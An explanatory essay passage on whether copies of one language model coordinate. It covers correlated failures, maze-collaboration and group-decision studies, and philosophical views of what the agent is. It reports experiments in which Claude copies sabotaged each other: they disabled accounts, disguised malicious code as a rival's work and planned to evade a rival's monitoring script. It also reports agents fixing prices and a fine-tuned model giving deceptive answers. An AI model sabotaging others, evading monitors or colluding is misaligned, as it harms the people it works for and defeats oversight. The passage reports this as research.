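All these figures depend on the assumption that the copies fail independently, but copies of one model often do not. The chance that an agent succeeds in all of k identical trials is usually called passᵏ (*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, 2026). Mehta cites a test in which GPT-4o had a 60 per cent success rate in one trial and a 25 per cent rate of succeeding in all eight. If the trials had been independent and the chance of success the same on every task, the second figure would have been 0.6⁸, or less than 2 per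 cent. Presumably GPT-4o succeeded almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others.

Mehta's own results show the same dependence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 81.5 per cent of questions correctly in a single run. A majority vote of three runs would have raised this to 91 per cent if their errors had been independent, but it reached only 82.2 per cent because the runs tended to fail on the same questions.

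Shared failures help when every copy must act and hurt when a majority is enough. Suppose every copy acts as expected in 99 per cent of situations, and in the other 1 per cent the same misleading detail stops them all. All hundred copies then act together 99 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent if their errors were independent. But the heating systems, which would almost never fail with independent errors, now fail on one evening in a hundred. Copies in separate deployments would fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared failure, depending on how much of the misleading information in one copy's context also appears in the others'.

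### Shared reasoning without shared goals

The depot agents share an interest as well as weights, because both firms gain from the delivery. Identical weights do not guarantee a shared interest, since an agent's goals depend heavily on its instructions. Two copies can use the same reasoning to pursue incompatible goals.

Anthropic tested such a case in experiments it published in August 2026. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same program, which ran on a machine all three could access. Each was told to use a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

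All the models it tested quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version so a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

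In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended with one agent locking the others out or was never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. The agents recognized that their instructions conflicted, apologized in messages left with the code, removed their malicious programs and asked a person to decide. Some copies locked the others out first and restored their access later. In several runs the copies held a contest to see whose version ran fastest, and the losers gave up their assignments. The copy working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

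The agents fought despite having the same weights, which if anything gave each side the same tactics. The experiment also can't show whether being copies helped them make peace, because all three agents in a run always used the same model. The truces also depended on messages and on changes that the other agents could see. Isolated copies could reach a similar result only if each habitually stopped to ask a person whenever it suspected a conflict. Each could do this without knowing what the others had done, but it would first need some sign of the conflict.

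Anthropic describes two other cases in which agents with separate interests behaved alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which reduced their total reward. In a market game, three to eight agents each tried to maximize their own profit. They fixed prices almost immediately when they had a private channel. When they didn't, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. The list was itself a channel, so this was not silent coordination in the sense used here.

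### Two copies in a maze

Copies that share a goal and can talk can still fail. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models six-by-six mazes. Each model first solved them alone, using two maps that each hid about half of the squares. Then two copies of the model received one map each and had to solve the maze by talking and agreeing on every move. A score of 1 meant they reached the goal.

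Nearly all the models did worse with a copy than alone, and some that solved the mazes well alone did much worse.

| Two copies of | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 |
| o3 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 |

In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as row then column without saying so, and the second used column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in both systems, so the mismatch was not obvious until the copies disagreed about a wall. The copies used different conventions despite having the same weights, but their contexts differed, since they had different maps and one had read the other's message.

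Claude Sonnet 4 did better with some other models than with a copy of itself. Two copies of Sonnet scored 0.48, while Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.68 or 0.86, depending on which model began. The two copies sometimes kept confirming a move they had already agreed on, or separated to explore different parts of the maze. The scoring program could not interpret separate exploration, so 0.48 is somewhat too low. A good opening message helped the weaker models a great deal. Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini scored much higher when o3 wrote just the first message for them, because o3 set out a system of coordinates in it.

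Anthropic found a similar weakness in groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. All four had a common set of facts that favoured the wrong option, and each also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 were right about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models between 17 and 36 per cent.

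Silent copies might still meet at the depots despite these failures, because they only need to pick the same name. The maze and the hiring decision require agents to combine information that only some of them have, as the muddy children do, and isolated copies could not attempt that. However, GPT-5's near-perfect score is not evidence that it can coordinate silently, because its copies could discover a misunderstanding and correct it.

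### Which thing is the agent?

The claim "the other copy reasons as I do" also depends on what "I" refers to. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews several answers that philosophers have proposed for language models.

If the agent is the model, meaning its weights and design, the manufacturer and the haulier are using one agent in two places. The two copies then share their reasoning by definition, and Binmore's objection applies because there is only one player. But that player still acts on different information in each place and cannot pass it between them. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the view that the agent is the model, partly because a model behaves too differently in different contexts to count as a single character. He also rejects the view that it is a particular machine, because one machine can serve many conversations at once and one conversation can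 move between machines.

Other views tie the agent to a conversation. On one, the agent is a virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation. The two depot agents are then separate but closely related, like twins. Chalmers prefers to identify the agent with the conversation's thread, even if the software switches to another model partway through, so two such agents could begin as copies and later stop being copies. Jonathan Birch doubts that anything in a conversation lasts long enough to count as one agent, because he sees too little connection between one step of the calculation and the next.

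Beckmann and Butlin consider the virtual instance a strong candidate for the agent, but add two views based on personas, the fairly stable characters that a model can adopt. The agent could be one persona within one conversation, or whatever in the model produces that persona in every conversation. On the second view, the two depot agents are the same agent if both have the usual persona of a helpful assistant.

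These views don't change how often the copies meet, but the work on personas identifies another way they can differ. In one experiment, a conversation gradually steered Qwen 3 32B towards talking about its own experience. The network's activity moved steadily away from the assistant's usual pattern, and the model began to describe itself as conscious. In another, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to half of a set of test questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none.

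A change of persona can change a model's goals too. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study that found a pattern of activity marking the tasks a model favours. In the assistant persona, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a fraudulent email, but in an "evil" persona it was strong for the fraudulent email. Two copies with the same weights could therefore have different goals even without different assignments. Both depot agents would probably keep the assistant persona in short, businesslike contexts, but a copy is less certain to keep it after a long, strange conversation.
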